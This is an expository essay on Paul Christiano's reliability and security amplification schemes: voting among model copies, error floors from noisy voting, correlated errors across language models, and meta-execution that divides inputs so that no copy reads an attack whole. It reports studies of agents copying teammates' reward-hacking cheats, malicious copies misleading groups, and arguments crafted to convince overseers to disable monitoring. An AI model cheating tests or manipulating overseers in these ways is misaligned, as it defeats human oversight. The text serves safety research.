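### When the bad copy is smarter

The scheme also depends on the copies having roughly equal abilities. Christiano gives the extreme example of a distribution that produces a friendly human with probability 1 − ε and a malicious superintelligence with probability ε. If two humans deliberate with the superintelligence, the superintelligence will probably have most of the influence, even when it is wrong. He doubts that any scheme could succeed in that situation.

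A bad copy that is much smarter than the others can do harm even if its own proposal never wins. When the two good copies disagree, its vote can decide between them, and it can support the proposal with a flaw too subtle for either of them to see. If the copies are equally able, the good ones can compensate by favouring the better proposal. If they are not, the bad copy's vote adds to the failure rate, and q has to include these cases as well as those in which the group adopts the bad copy's own proposal. At worst, q approaches 1 and the failure rate rises towards 3ε, because a group of three is about three times as likely to include a bad copy as a single copy is to be bad.

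Supervision has a similar problem when abilities differ. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models a chain in which weaker systems supervise stronger ones in stages. It measures the gap between them in Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeded less than 52% of the time against a system 400 points stronger than the baseline overseer, and less often as the gap grew. The model didn't include voting among copies, so this figure doesn't estimate q, but it suggests that adding supervisors of the same strength may not make up for a large gap.

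Copies of one model should meet the condition better than a panel of different models. But the copies are still not quite evenly matched, because a bad copy can devote all its effort to misleading the others, while the good copies also have to solve the problem.

Even honest deliberation leaves each copy less time to think about what to do, because the copy must also explain its own proposals and criticise those of others. Redundant circuits don't have this problem, since each works exactly as it would alone. If each copy has a day and spends half of it in discussion, the group has only the ideas that its members can develop in the other half. Christiano did not know whether the group could make up for this loss.

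### A vote that can itself fail

So far we have assumed that only the copies can fail and that the group always carries out the winning proposal correctly. John von Neumann dropped the equivalent assumption for computers in 1952, when he asked how to compute reliably when every logic gate is unreliable, including the gates that do the voting. Evans and Schulman (2003) describe the problem and extend its solution in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*.

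Take a gate that outputs the majority of three inputs but gives the opposite result with probability η. Suppose each input is wrong with probability a, independently of the others. The majority of the inputs is then wrong with probability M = 3a² − 2a³. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails, so its error rate is

(1 − η)M + η(1 − M).

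Von Neumann noticed that when a gate that takes the majority vote of three inputs fails at least 1/6 of the time, its output is wrong more often than its inputs, for any input error rate below one half. For example, if the gate fails 1/6 of the time, inputs that are wrong 10% of the time produce an output that is wrong 18.5% of the time. The gate adds more errors than the vote removes, so repeating the vote moves the result closer to a coin toss. Von Neumann showed that reliable computation was possible when gates failed less than 0.73% of the time. In 1991, Hajek and Weller found the exact limit for formulas, which are circuits in which each gate's output feeds at most one other gate. They proved that formulas built from noisy three-input gates can compute reliably if the gates fail less than 1/6 of the time, but not otherwise. Evans and Schulman found the limit for gates with any odd number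 of inputs. For five inputs, it is about 23%.

When the gate fails less than 1/6 of the time, repeated voting can lower the error rate, but only to a floor. Setting the output error equal to the input error a and solving for a gives this floor, which is about 1.03% when the gate fails 1% of the time, 15% when it fails 10%, and 31% when it fails 15%.

A short program can count the copies' votes with hardly any mistakes, but the winning proposal still has to be carried out. If a fresh copy does that alone and fails 1% of the time, the group will also fail about 1% of the time, however well it deliberated. Distillation can also set a minimum failure rate, since the fast model may have faults that the group it imitates lacks. Christiano accepted that the reliability of the human and of the training procedure both limit what reliability amplification can achieve.

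### Balancing reliability against capability

Capability amplification makes a group more capable but less reliable, while reliability amplification does the reverse. Christiano hoped to alternate them so that both capability and reliability rise over time. He acknowledged that one could instead look for a way to combine copies without ever reducing reliability, but he thought this was strictly harder than solving the two problems separately.

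In the earlier example, ten copies share a task that any one of them can spoil. Here three such groups vote, with q at zero. If each copy fails 0.1% of the time, a group of ten fails about 1% of the time, and the vote reduces this to about 0.03%, so the system ends up more capable and more reliable than it was at the start. If each copy fails 1% of the time, a group fails 9.6% of the time, and the vote reduces this only to 2.6%, which is worse than a single copy. Since the vote turns a failure rate of 10ε into about 3(10ε)², or 300ε², the system breaks even when each copy fails about 1 time in 300 (about 0.35% without the approximations).

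The order of the steps matters too. The thirty copies could instead form ten trios, each of which votes on one part of the task before anyone combines the parts. If each copy fails 1% of the time, each trio fails 0.03% of the time and the combined result fails 0.3% of the time, which makes this order almost nine times as reliable.

| Failure rate of one copy | Order in each cycle | After one cycle | After two | After three |
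|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | divide, then vote | 0.03% | 0.003% | 0.00002% |
| 1% | divide, then vote | 2.6% | 13% | 86% |
| 1% | vote, then divide | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.0002% |

In computer design, voting after each module can prevent far more failures than voting only on the final output. Lyons and Vanderkulk considered a computer with a 37% chance of running without failure for as long as its average time to failure. Using three such computers and voting on their final outputs would lower the success rate to 31%. Dividing the computer into 60 modules and voting after each one would raise it to 95%, given perfect voting circuits. If the voting circuits work 99.9% of the time, reaching 95% takes 67 modules. The highest achievable success rate is then 98.8%, with 1,000 modules. Beyond that, the extra voting circuits introduce more failures than they prevent.

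Christiano's code for ALBA, his 2016 prototype of iterated amplification, runs the vote directly before the step that combines the copies. He considered this enough progress to move the problem from a list marked "will fail" to one marked "needs improvement".

Distillation makes the order even more important. Suppose training a new model adds failures at a rate η. If the new copies vote on each part before anyone combines the parts, a failure rate of ε becomes about 30ε² + η after one cycle. The failure rate can settle at a low level only if η is no more than about 1 in 120. If developers instead distil the group after the vote, and the new copies divide up the next task without voting first, the rate becomes 300ε² + η, and η can be no more than about 1 in 1,200.

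All these figures assume that q is zero, meaning that a lone bad copy never determines the result. Otherwise, a vote multiplies a small failure rate by about 3q, so a tenfold division followed by a vote multiplies it by about 30q. Reliability then improves only if q is below 1/30, however low the initial failure rate. With q at 0.1, copies that fail 0.1% of the time produce a system that fails 0.32% of the time, rather than 0.03%. A second layer of voting, in which three trios each act as a single voter, would multiply the rate by 0.3 again. Together the two layers would roughly cancel the tenfold increase, but they use nine copies for every part.

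In the better of two cases Christiano considers, voting reduces the failure rate ε to something like ε², as it does when two good copies can always agree. He argues that the plan is then almost certain to work if ε starts low enough. Suppose a vote loses as much capability as two rounds of capability amplification gain. Developers can then run three rounds for each vote and still increase capability overall. The three rounds multiply the failure rate by a thousand, but the vote then reduces it from 1,000ε to about 3,000,000ε², which is less than ε as long as copies initially fail less than once in three million tries.

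He thinks the other case more likely, in which good copies sometimes fail to agree or to recognise a bad proposal, and voting only divides the failure rate by some constant. Say that reliability amplification divides the failure rate by R and lowers capability by Δ, while capability amplification multiplies the failure rate by R′ and raises capability by Δ′. Both can improve over time only if

Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

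In words, the capability gained per unit of reliability lost must exceed the capability lost per unit of reliability regained. The condition uses logarithms because, over repeated rounds, changes in failure rate multiply while changes in capability add. For example, if dividing a task multiplies failures by ten and q is 0.1, a vote divides them by 3.3. Undoing one division then takes about 1.9 votes, so each vote can reduce capability by at most 52% of what a division gains. If q is 0.25, a vote divides failures by only 1.33, so undoing one division takes eight votes and the limit for each falls to 12%. Eight layers of voting would need 6,561 copies for each part. Christiano called the condition "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing". He also required the whole procedure to be efficient enough to supply a training signal.

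The condition considerably simplifies capability by treating it as a single number. In *capability amplification*, Christiano defines an obstruction as a measure of a policy that an amplification procedure cannot always increase. If the ability to hold a long argument in mind were an obstruction, and discussion left each copy less time to do this, extra rounds might not restore the ability lost through the vote, even if the copies improved at everything else.

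### Protection from reinforcement learning

The argument so far applies best to imitation, because a model that faithfully imitates a group also copies its failures. Christiano pointed out that pure reinforcement learning already provides some protection, because the overseer scores the agent's actions and the agent learns to choose the action with the highest average score. If scores run from 0 to 1, an overseer that fails 1% of the time can change any action's average score by at most 0.01. A disastrous action that deserves 0 might average 0.01, while a good one that deserves 0.9 would still average at least 0.89. The agent should therefore avoid the disastrous action every time, even though the overseer sometimes approves of it.

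This does not protect against a disastrous action that the overseer reliably approves. Even when failures are random, the agent may confuse two actions whose deserved scores differ by less than about 0.01. Christiano also cautioned that training never finds the best action with perfect precision. Any remaining failure rate would grow again once copies shared a task, so developers might still need reliability amplification.

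## How far voting corrects errors in language models

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved a puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake by calling a small language model several million times and voting on every move. This is the clearest case so far of voting correcting errors in language models as it does in circuits.

### A million moves

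The puzzle is Towers of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. When earlier researchers asked leading models to write out a whole solution, the models usually managed five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

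Meyerson and colleagues used separate model calls for each move. A copy of gpt-4.1-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, received the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the position after it. Fresh copies answered the same prompt until one answer led every other by three votes. The move and position in that answer then went into the prompt for the next move.

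Suppose a copy is right with probability p, and all the wrong copies give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

For a copy that errs once in 1,000 moves, (1 − p)/p is about 0.001. With a required lead of three votes (k = 3), the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle is about 0.1%. A single copy without voting would make about 1,049 mistakes. A lead of two would give a 35% chance of a perfect solution, and an ordinary majority vote of three would give only a 4% chance.

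Voting until one answer leads by three takes hardly more votes than the ordinary majority, because the first three copies nearly always agree. The average is 3.006 votes per move, with the extra votes going to moves on which copies disagree. Raising the required lead by one vote divides the failure rate by about 1,000, so a puzzle a thousand times longer would need a lead of only four.

All this depends on voting after each move. If each copy made many moves between votes, two copies would rarely produce identical sequences, and Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves between votes.

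### Moves that failed together

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues in effect carried out the joint-failure test by running the model twice on 10,000 random moves. It got none of them wrong both times, which rules out an overseer like B. But at an error rate of one in 1,000, each run would contain only about ten errors, too few to reveal a handful of unusually hard moves.

The full run showed that errors were more likely on some moves than on others. If every move were equally hard, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two moves at most. This happened much more often when the researchers allowed very long answers, and more often still when their software repaired badly formatted ones. Excessive length and bad formatting were both signs that the copy's reasoning had gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (words or pieces of words) were wrong roughly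 one time in ten. The researchers therefore discarded any answer that ran past 750 tokens or broke the format, and drew another. Such answers were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it removed many of the cases where the first two votes were both wrong.

Move 10,241 took 18 votes, far more than any other move. In the published wrong answers, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end, so it took disk 14 to be on top of a peg instead of disk 2. Two of these answers make the same illegal move but write down the resulting position differently, and they counted as separate candidates because votes had to match exactly. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing when the researchers drew more samples, but the vote would have been closer if the copies that misread the list had all written the same answer.

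No adversary chose the positions in the puzzle. One who could would have started with move 10,241 and looked for worse. The prompt also gave a strategy that determines each move, so there is only one right answer at each step and copies that answer correctly always agree. Meyerson and colleagues say they tested carrying out a plan, not devising one. In a smaller experiment on multiplying long numbers, they let the copies decide how to divide the problem and vote on the division. The system got every five-digit multiplication right and 95% of six-digit ones, but each multiplication also has only one right answer.

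### An argument from 2023

Two years earlier, it was unclear whether extra computing power could produce this kind of reliability. In the comments on Holden Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), a reader compared neural networks with randomized algorithms. If an algorithm is right at least two thirds of the time on every input, the error of a majority vote falls exponentially with the number of runs. The reader pointed out that the error of neural networks had fallen only as an inverse power of the computation used, with an exponent below one. If the exponent were one half, cutting errors tenfold would take a hundred times the computation. The reader expected AI to do things 10 or 100 times more impressive before it became 99.9% reliable at what it could already do.

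Karnofsky replied that people are unreliable too, but become reliable when it matters by taking more care, trying several approaches and checking one another's work. He thought AI systems might do the same. The reader agreed that they might, but knew of no method in which the amount of work grew only with the logarithm of the reliability required.

The million-move run needed that much computation, so the pessimistic view no longer holds for tasks of its kind. But the reader's comparison was based on an algorithm that is usually right on *every* input. A few dozen votes bring the error below 1% if a copy fails on a third of its tries, but it takes more than 13,000 if the copy fails on 49%. The average error would therefore fall slowly on a mixture of questions that includes many with failure rates near 50%, however quickly it fell on the easy ones.

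### Different models, the same wrong answers

Polling different models may not avoid shared errors, because different models often choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they had chosen the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with an expected 13%.

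Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often, even after allowing for those similarities, which suggests that better models may be harder to combine usefully. Agreement between models also affects oversight by a single judge. Kim and colleagues found that a model used to grade others overrates less accurate models because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too.

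These figures cover only cases where two models are both wrong, so they don't show how often that happens. Some of the agreement could come from mistakes in the answer key. The figures matter because when most votes are wrong, the right answer can still win only if the wrong votes are split among different options, and language models tend to choose the same wrong option.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. This comparison is a little unfair to voting, since weaker models had equal votes and the majority may still have beaten a typical member. The paper also concludes that the group collectively knows the answers, because at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.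 That conclusion is too strong, because if the questions had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

A better measure would account for both how often models fail together and whether their wrong answers match. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses such a measure. It takes five answers per question from each of two models, pairs them up, and divides the number of pairs with the same wrong answer by the number with at least one wrong answer. Applied to two copies of one overseer, the measure would be at most 0.5% for A, and 100% for B if its copies chose the same wrong answer.

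When ten copies work on ten parts of a task, failure on one part could also make failure on the others more likely. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable link between one model's errors on different questions when it answered each independently. Links appeared when all the questions shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Giving each copy its own seed and examples should therefore help keep failures on different parts independent, though it won't help with a question that is hard for every copy.

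For hard questions, Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measured the effect of rewording on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Of the questions the median model got wrong in the original wording, it got 64% right in at least one other wording, but only 28% right in most wordings. A vote across wordings would therefore correct roughly 28% of its errors. It would also turn some correct answers into wrong ones, because every benchmark tested had questions that a model got right in the original wording and wrong in most others.

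### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try. When a model had to be right on repeated tries and across a whole family, the average for those five fell to 85.8%.

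The drop is smaller than random failure would produce, so the failures must be concentrated in some families. If passing a family takes sixteen right answers (four tries at each of four variants), a model that failed independently on 3% of all tries would pass only 61% of families.

Whether voting would fix these errors depends on how they are spread within a family. At 97% accuracy, a model gives about 65 wrong answers in 2,176 tries. If these all fall in the 14% of families it doesn't pass, those families average three or four wrong answers out of sixteen. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over a family's variants, the model fails on each variant about one time in five, and a vote would mostly correct this. If they all fall on one variant, the model gets that variant wrong nearly every time, and voting will not help. The family scores alone are not enough to distinguish these cases.

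Kelly and colleagues built each family of exam questions from one that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores understate reliability on ordinary easy questions. Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text.

Other visual tests suggest that many of these errors are shared. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), all the models tested failed on the same 61.8% of the counting questions. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by cause and found that, on tasks where at least five models failed, typically 80% of the failing models did so for the same reason. A vote on what a picture contains may therefore be much less reliable than a vote on the next move in a puzzle.

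### No good proposal, or a good one not picked

A group can fail because none of its copies proposes a good answer, or because one does and the group picks another. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, measured these two failures separately. They had GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, fix real software bugs, and checked the fixes with hidden tests. A single attempt succeeded on 67.0% of tasks. With eight attempts, at least one was correct on 79.0% of tasks, and their selection method chose a correct one on 76.4%.

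The group therefore failed on 23.6% of tasks. On 21% of tasks, no copy proposed a working repair. On the other 2.6%, at least one copy did, but the group picked a repair that didn't work. A perfect vote could have fixed only these 2.6%. Drawing more proposals might help further, but not on tasks where the model has no chance of producing a good one, which Sunkaraneni and colleagues call blind spots.

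In their method, some copies act as critics and reject bad proposals, and others compare the survivors in pairs, which is closer to Christiano's approval vote than counting matching answers would be. On two sets of mathematics problems, it recovered 85% and 77% of the gain available from extra proposals, and did substantially better than a majority vote. This is encouraging for Christiano's scheme because it suggests that copies can often recognise a good answer that most of them did not give.

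Recognition still needs some information about quality. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that an abundance of good proposals doesn't supply it, much as in Christiano's case of 99 good answers and one bad. But a weak signal can be enough. Suppose a copy comparing a good proposal with a bad one prefers the good one with probability ½ + σ. With k proposals, at least one of them good, and r independent comparisons of each pair, the chance of picking a bad one is at most

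k²e^(−2rσ²),

even without critics. They measured σ for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model choosing among a fixed set of repairs. It was 0.04 at first and 0.09 once the model could see more of the surrounding code. With eight proposals, bringing the bound down to 1% takes about 2,700 comparisons per pair in the first case and 540 in the second. Showing the copies more of the code was worth a fivefold saving in votes.

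The theorem requires the advantage σ on every pair, but the measured values are averages, which could hide pairs on which the copies usually prefer the bad repair. Qwen recovered 24% of the available gain without the extra code and only 40% with it.

### Talking before voting

Discussion could supply some of the missing information, but it can also spread one copy's failure to the others. In the experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, each programming problem included a faulty test that no honest solution could pass, and the instructions forbade writing code to get around it. Agents cheated 4% of the time when they saw only honest work in the team's record, and 94% of the time when they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

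In Christiano's scheme, nobody has accepted anything when the discussion starts, so a better comparison is an experiment whose record contained no verdicts. One cheater among six teammates led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number fell to 12 when an honest teammate had posted a warning about the faulty test, and to 2 after two warnings.

These rates allow a rough estimate for three copies that each cheat 7% of the time when alone, as the agents in the study did. In 18.2% of cases, exactly one copy starts out cheating, and the vote goes wrong if at least one of the other two imitates it. In another 1.4%, two or more start out cheating, so the vote goes wrong regardless. The estimate assumes that the other two decide independently whether to imitate the cheater.

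| What the honest copies see before voting | Share who copy the cheat | Vote goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 1.4% |
| The cheat, with no verdict | 76% | 18.5% |
| The cheat and one warning | 15% | 6.4% |
| The cheat and two warnings | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| The cheat, rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% | 11.7% |
| The cheat, marked as accepted | 94% | 19.5% |

A copy working alone would fail 7% of the time. A group whose copies see one another's work before they vote therefore fails more often than a single copy, unless fewer than about 17% of honest copies follow a cheat they see. One warning is just enough to bring the share below that threshold.

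The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet about a third of the agents that saw the cheat afterwards copied it. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record held no verdict, but 82% did when it already marked the cheat as accepted. An honest copy would therefore have to notice the problem and object before the group reached a decision. In the experiment, no copy had to notice the problem first, because the experimenters arranged the warnings in advance.

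The table probably overstates the danger for ordinary work, where honest effort can also succeed and cheating is less tempting. The effect also varies by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but this may not hold in every setting. In another experiment the study cites, an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

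The safest change to Christiano's scheme would be to have each copy write down its proposal before reading any others. If the discussion then moves the group towards a proposal that only one copy had made, fresh copies that have not seen the discussion could judge it. Fresh copies seem to help. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents that continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. But fresh copies could not question the proposal's author, which the discussion was meant to let copies do.

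## Reducing input-specific failure by dividing up the input

Voting does not help against an input that makes every copy fail. Christiano's meta-execution therefore arranges the work so that no copy reads the whole input.

### Messages and pointers

Copies in this scheme communicate through short text messages, which can contain pointers to other messages or to copies. A reader sees each pointer only as a label, such as [blue], and has to take a separate step to see what it points to. A long book can be written as "the book with first chapter [a] and remaining chapters [b]", with further pointers inside [a] and [b], so that every message stays short.

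The first copy receives a message asking what an agent in state [red] should do after receiving input [blue]. The copy can do four things: view what a pointer such as [red] refers to, create a new copy, ask a copy a question and read the answer, or finish by replying to whoever asked. Once the first copy replies, software turns the reply into an action. If the reply is full of pointers, the software can ask for its first character, then for the rest, and keep breaking down its questions until they are yes-or-no questions.

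Suppose the input is a note that reads "Send passwords". Three copies can determine whether the note is a request to reveal a secret.

| Copy | What it reads | What it does | What it never sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Does [note] ask its reader to reveal a secret?", then "the sentence with words [a] and [b]" | asks copy 2 about [a] and copy 3 about [b], then replies "yes" | either word of the note |
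| 2 | "What does [a] tell someone to do?", then "Send" | replies "to pass something to another person" | the word "passwords", and the original question |
| 3 | "Do people usually keep [b] secret?", then "passwords" | replies "yes" | the word "Send", and the original question |

A budget of operations limits the work, and the first copy might start with a billion. Looking behind a pointer uses one operation, and so does sending a question. A copy that asks a question passes on part of its budget with it, and the copy that answers returns whatever it has not used. The note takes five operations, three for copy 1 and one for each of the others. A copy that runs out must reply at once, but it can reply that it needs more.

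Messages never change after they are written. A copy that asks for a sorted version of a list gets a pointer to a new list, and the old pointer still leads to the unsorted one. Copies don't change either. Once copy 2 has answered, copy 1 can ask its next question of either a version of copy 2 that remembers the exchange or the original, which doesn't. Christiano chose this design because each copy then only has to give an accurate and helpful reply. If copies could edit one another's messages, each would also need to know what the others were relying on. The design also helps with security, because a misled copy can spread harm only through the messages it writes, and the copy that asked it a question can go back to the version that existed before it was misled.

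### What the attacker no longer controls

An attacker who writes the note chooses the words that copies 2 and 3 read. But apart from the note's bare outline, copy 1 reads only what other copies write, and those copies try not to write anything that a copy would handle badly. Christiano hopes that an attacker will have to overcome this effort as well as find a weakness, which should make attacks harder to find.

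He looked for obstructions, meaning kinds of weakness that a round of security amplification would not make much harder to exploit, and considered three candidates. He could not argue convincingly that meta-execution would deal with any of them, and aimed only to explain why it might.

### A phrase that makes any copy fail

If every copy fails when it reads the words "not playing solitaire", an attacker only has to include those words in the input. Christiano wants a defence against weaknesses nobody has found and attackers smarter than the defenders, so he rules out the obvious solution of having the group discover the phrase and block it.

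Under meta-execution, a copy might receive "the sentence with list of words [x]". It can give each word to a separate copy and combine their replies into a meaning, such as "the claim that [x] has property [y]", where [y] stands for "does not have property [z]" and [z] stands for "is currently doing [w]". The group can then reason about the sentence although no copy has read the phrase or had any reason to think of it. Christiano also considers copies that fail when they only think of the phrase. Such a copy could fail after reading "not playing so", while guessing how the sentence would end.

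In a later discussion he sketched how copies might work out what a sentence means. They try every way of cutting it in two, ask for the most plausible meanings of each part, and then ask how plausible each combination is. They repeat this on each part until they reach single words. He admitted that the full procedure is exponentially slow. A twenty-word sentence requires more than a billion (3¹⁹) questions about what a phrase means. Only 210 different phrases are involved, so saving and reusing the answers would avoid almost all of these questions.

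Christiano would also spread the work over several rounds of amplification. In one round, copies could divide a thousand-word message into sentences and read each sentence whole. In another, they could divide the sentences into words.

The phrase can still turn up, because copies write many messages as they work and cannot identify which words to avoid. An attacker might describe somebody putting away a pack of cards and hope that a copy uses the phrase to summarise the scene. Christiano proposes that copies behave partly at random. Suppose a copy has ten equally good ways to word a message, and one of them contains the phrase. If it chooses at random, the chance of failure falls from 100% to 10%. This is low enough for voting to work, since a majority of eleven copies then fails about 0.03% of the time.

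Random wording therefore turns a certain failure into an occasional one, and voting then makes the occasional failure rare. But each voter needs its own separately worded message. If one copy writes a single message and eleven others read it, all eleven will fail together 10% of the time, and voting will not reduce that rate.

The group also has to vote on every risky message. If twenty messages each have a 10% chance of failing and one failure spoils the answer, the group still fails 43% of the time with a vote of three on each message, and 0.6% of the time with a vote of eleven.

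Random wording doesn't help with phrases that are hard to avoid. If six of the ten wordings contain the phrase, each reader fails 60% of the time, and voting makes failure more likely. Christiano accepts this, and considers copies that fail on words as common as "one more" too insecure to start from. A phrase that is rare in general but natural for one subject is a harder case, because the attacker can choose the subject. He thinks engineering such a situation would be quite a bit harder than saying the phrase directly. This is plausible, but it depends on how freely the copies can vary their wording.

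### An argument that convinces without good reason

An input can also attack through its reasoning, whatever its wording. Suppose an overseer judges people's arguments well enough that hearing them makes its beliefs more accurate. Developers want it to judge arguments from a system much cleverer than any person. Some of these might convince it of almost anything, true or false. Handling the words one at a time doesn't protect against this, because somebody still has to decide whether the argument works.

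Christiano hopes to divide up the judging as well. A copy would ask "does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?" and work out in general terms how to answer, instead of reading the argument and noticing whether it feels right. The copy would then look at an outline of all the steps and decide whether someone who had gone through them ought to believe the conclusion.

This approach comes from his explanation of what makes an argument unreasonably convincing. If you knew you were going to hear an argument from a particular source, judge it correctly and come to believe X, you would accept X now. So if an argument persuades you, but a full account of how it persuaded you does not, you misjudged the argument.

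Suppose a system argues in thirty steps that its overseers should switch off their monitoring, and the outline of the argument still looks convincing. One step may contain a trick that makes an invalid inference look valid, in which case the copies can divide that step into smaller parts. Or the outline itself may be misleading. The copies can then outline the process by which they judged it, judge that new outline, and so on.

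An attacker could defeat this approach with an argument that stays convincing at every level. Christiano calls such an argument a fixed point and accepts that it would be an obstacle, since no number of rounds could make an attack harder to find than the fixed point. But he is not sure that it should count as an attack. He finds it hard to think of an example that is plainly wrong, and if people still endorse their reasons after examining them at every level, it seems odd to call the argument unreasonable.

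This is too optimistic, because a false belief that all the copies share could survive any amount of examination. If every copy assumes that a system is safe once it has passed all its tests, an argument that relies on this assumption will look sound in full, in outline and in an outline of the outline. The copies will endorse their reasons even though the conclusion may be disastrous. Christiano thought a more mundane failure was much more likely, in which people cannot judge arguments in this indirect way and have to go back to reading them whole.

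### An intuition that has no smaller parts

Some judgments may be impossible to divide into smaller parts. Christiano imagines questions that a person can answer within twenty seconds without being able to say anything about where the answer came from. Most such answers may be right, but a few may be badly wrong. In his example, someone considers a thought experiment about simulations and torture, panics and gives an irrational answer. An attacker could construct a case in which the outcome depends entirely on a question like that.

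The copies can't inspect how the intuition works, but they can change how they use it. They can ask the question in many versions with the details varied at random, in case one odd detail caused the reaction. They can look for general reasons to distrust intuition on this kind of question. They can also treat the reaction as evidence. If a thought experiment makes people feel that doing X is extraordinarily important, that is a reason to take X seriously, but it doesn't prove that X is that important.

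Varying the details, like varying the wording, won't help if a person gets most of the versions wrong. Christiano doubts that anyone could then justify calling the intuition a weakness.

Sometimes there are clear grounds for correcting an intuition. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and a host who knows where the prize is opens another door with nothing behind it. Most people feel that the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the prize, however one describes the doors. But counting the cases shows that switching to the other closed door wins two times out of three. The copies could do this count and correct the intuition. For most moral intuitions there is no similar calculation, so Christiano's doubt is much harder to answer.

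### Why meta-execution is not enough

In the later note conceding that meta-execution cannot work on its own, Christiano still called the basic approach plausible, but he did not explain the problem. The most likely reason appears in his follow-up, *Universality and security amplification*, which discusses an example from Wei Dai, a computer engineer and persistent critic of the scheme. A fluent translator has learned from many examples, but may be able to use that knowledge only by reading a whole sentence. Copies that each see a single word can't use it, but showing a copy the whole sentence weakens the protection because so much of the attacker's text can reach it at once.

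In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano told a commenter that one of their earlier remarks had forced him to lower his goals for security amplification, and that the point was simple enough that he should have seen it in advance. He believed the scheme would still work in a slightly different form. In the follow-up, he proposed to keep dividing questions and accept that the group would lose some abilities.

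### Weaknesses that training adds

Dividing up the input is meant to remove weaknesses that a model has inherited from the people it imitates. Suppose a group of copies avoids a phrase that would make a single copy fail, and developers distil the group into a new model. The new model should be less vulnerable to that phrase, but training may have made it vulnerable to something else, such as a string of meaningless characters that wouldn't affect a person.

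Another round of amplification might make the string harder to exploit. But that round also ends with distillation, which can introduce new weaknesses, and the fast model people use always comes straight from training. Christiano therefore hoped for models as secure as the learning algorithms that produce them, and treated the security of those algorithms as a separate problem.

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, the critique mentioned earlier, Yudkowsky asks how quickly safety degrades as imitation becomes less exact. A model that behaves exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points would be almost as trustworthy as he is. A model that people merely can't tell apart from a human would be much less trustworthy, because it could do harm in any way that people can't detect. For example, people can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but not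 that it does nothing else. Yudkowsky imagines one that also manipulates the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals.

Christiano replied that perfect imitation isn't plausible and that he doesn't depend on it. He wants a smarter overseer to examine how the model arrives at its actions, which he calls informed oversight, and further methods for finding situations in which the model would behave badly. Security amplification can't replace informed oversight, because the distillation step needs it. He thought both problems were hard, and he listed the possibility that either is impossible to solve among the obstacles that might make his whole approach fail.

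### A harmful program made of harmless steps

The list comes from a contest in which Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. Eric Langlois won $3,000 for objecting that meta-execution seems to be Turing complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation a computer can, given enough time and memory. One pointer can lead to a program's data and another can record the current position in the program. So some group of copies would run any program that somebody wrote into its input. A particular group need not do so, but Langlois suspected that any group able to answer general questions probably would.

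No copy has to misbehave for this to happen. A copy might receive the message "The current symbol is 1. Apply rule [r] and pass on the result." It looks up the rule, writes a 0 and hands the work to the next copy. This step is harmless and contains nothing that could corrupt the copy. But millions of such steps could produce whatever answer the attacker wants, and the group would give that answer as its own. A budget limits how long the program can run, but a program could still do a lot of harm in a billion operations.

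Langlois compared this to return-oriented programming, an attack in which an intruder makes a computer run fragments of its existing code in a new order, without adding any code. Gwern Branwen's *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, which collects unexpected examples, concludes that Turing completeness will almost inevitably appear in any reasonably complex system unless somebody actively prevents it.

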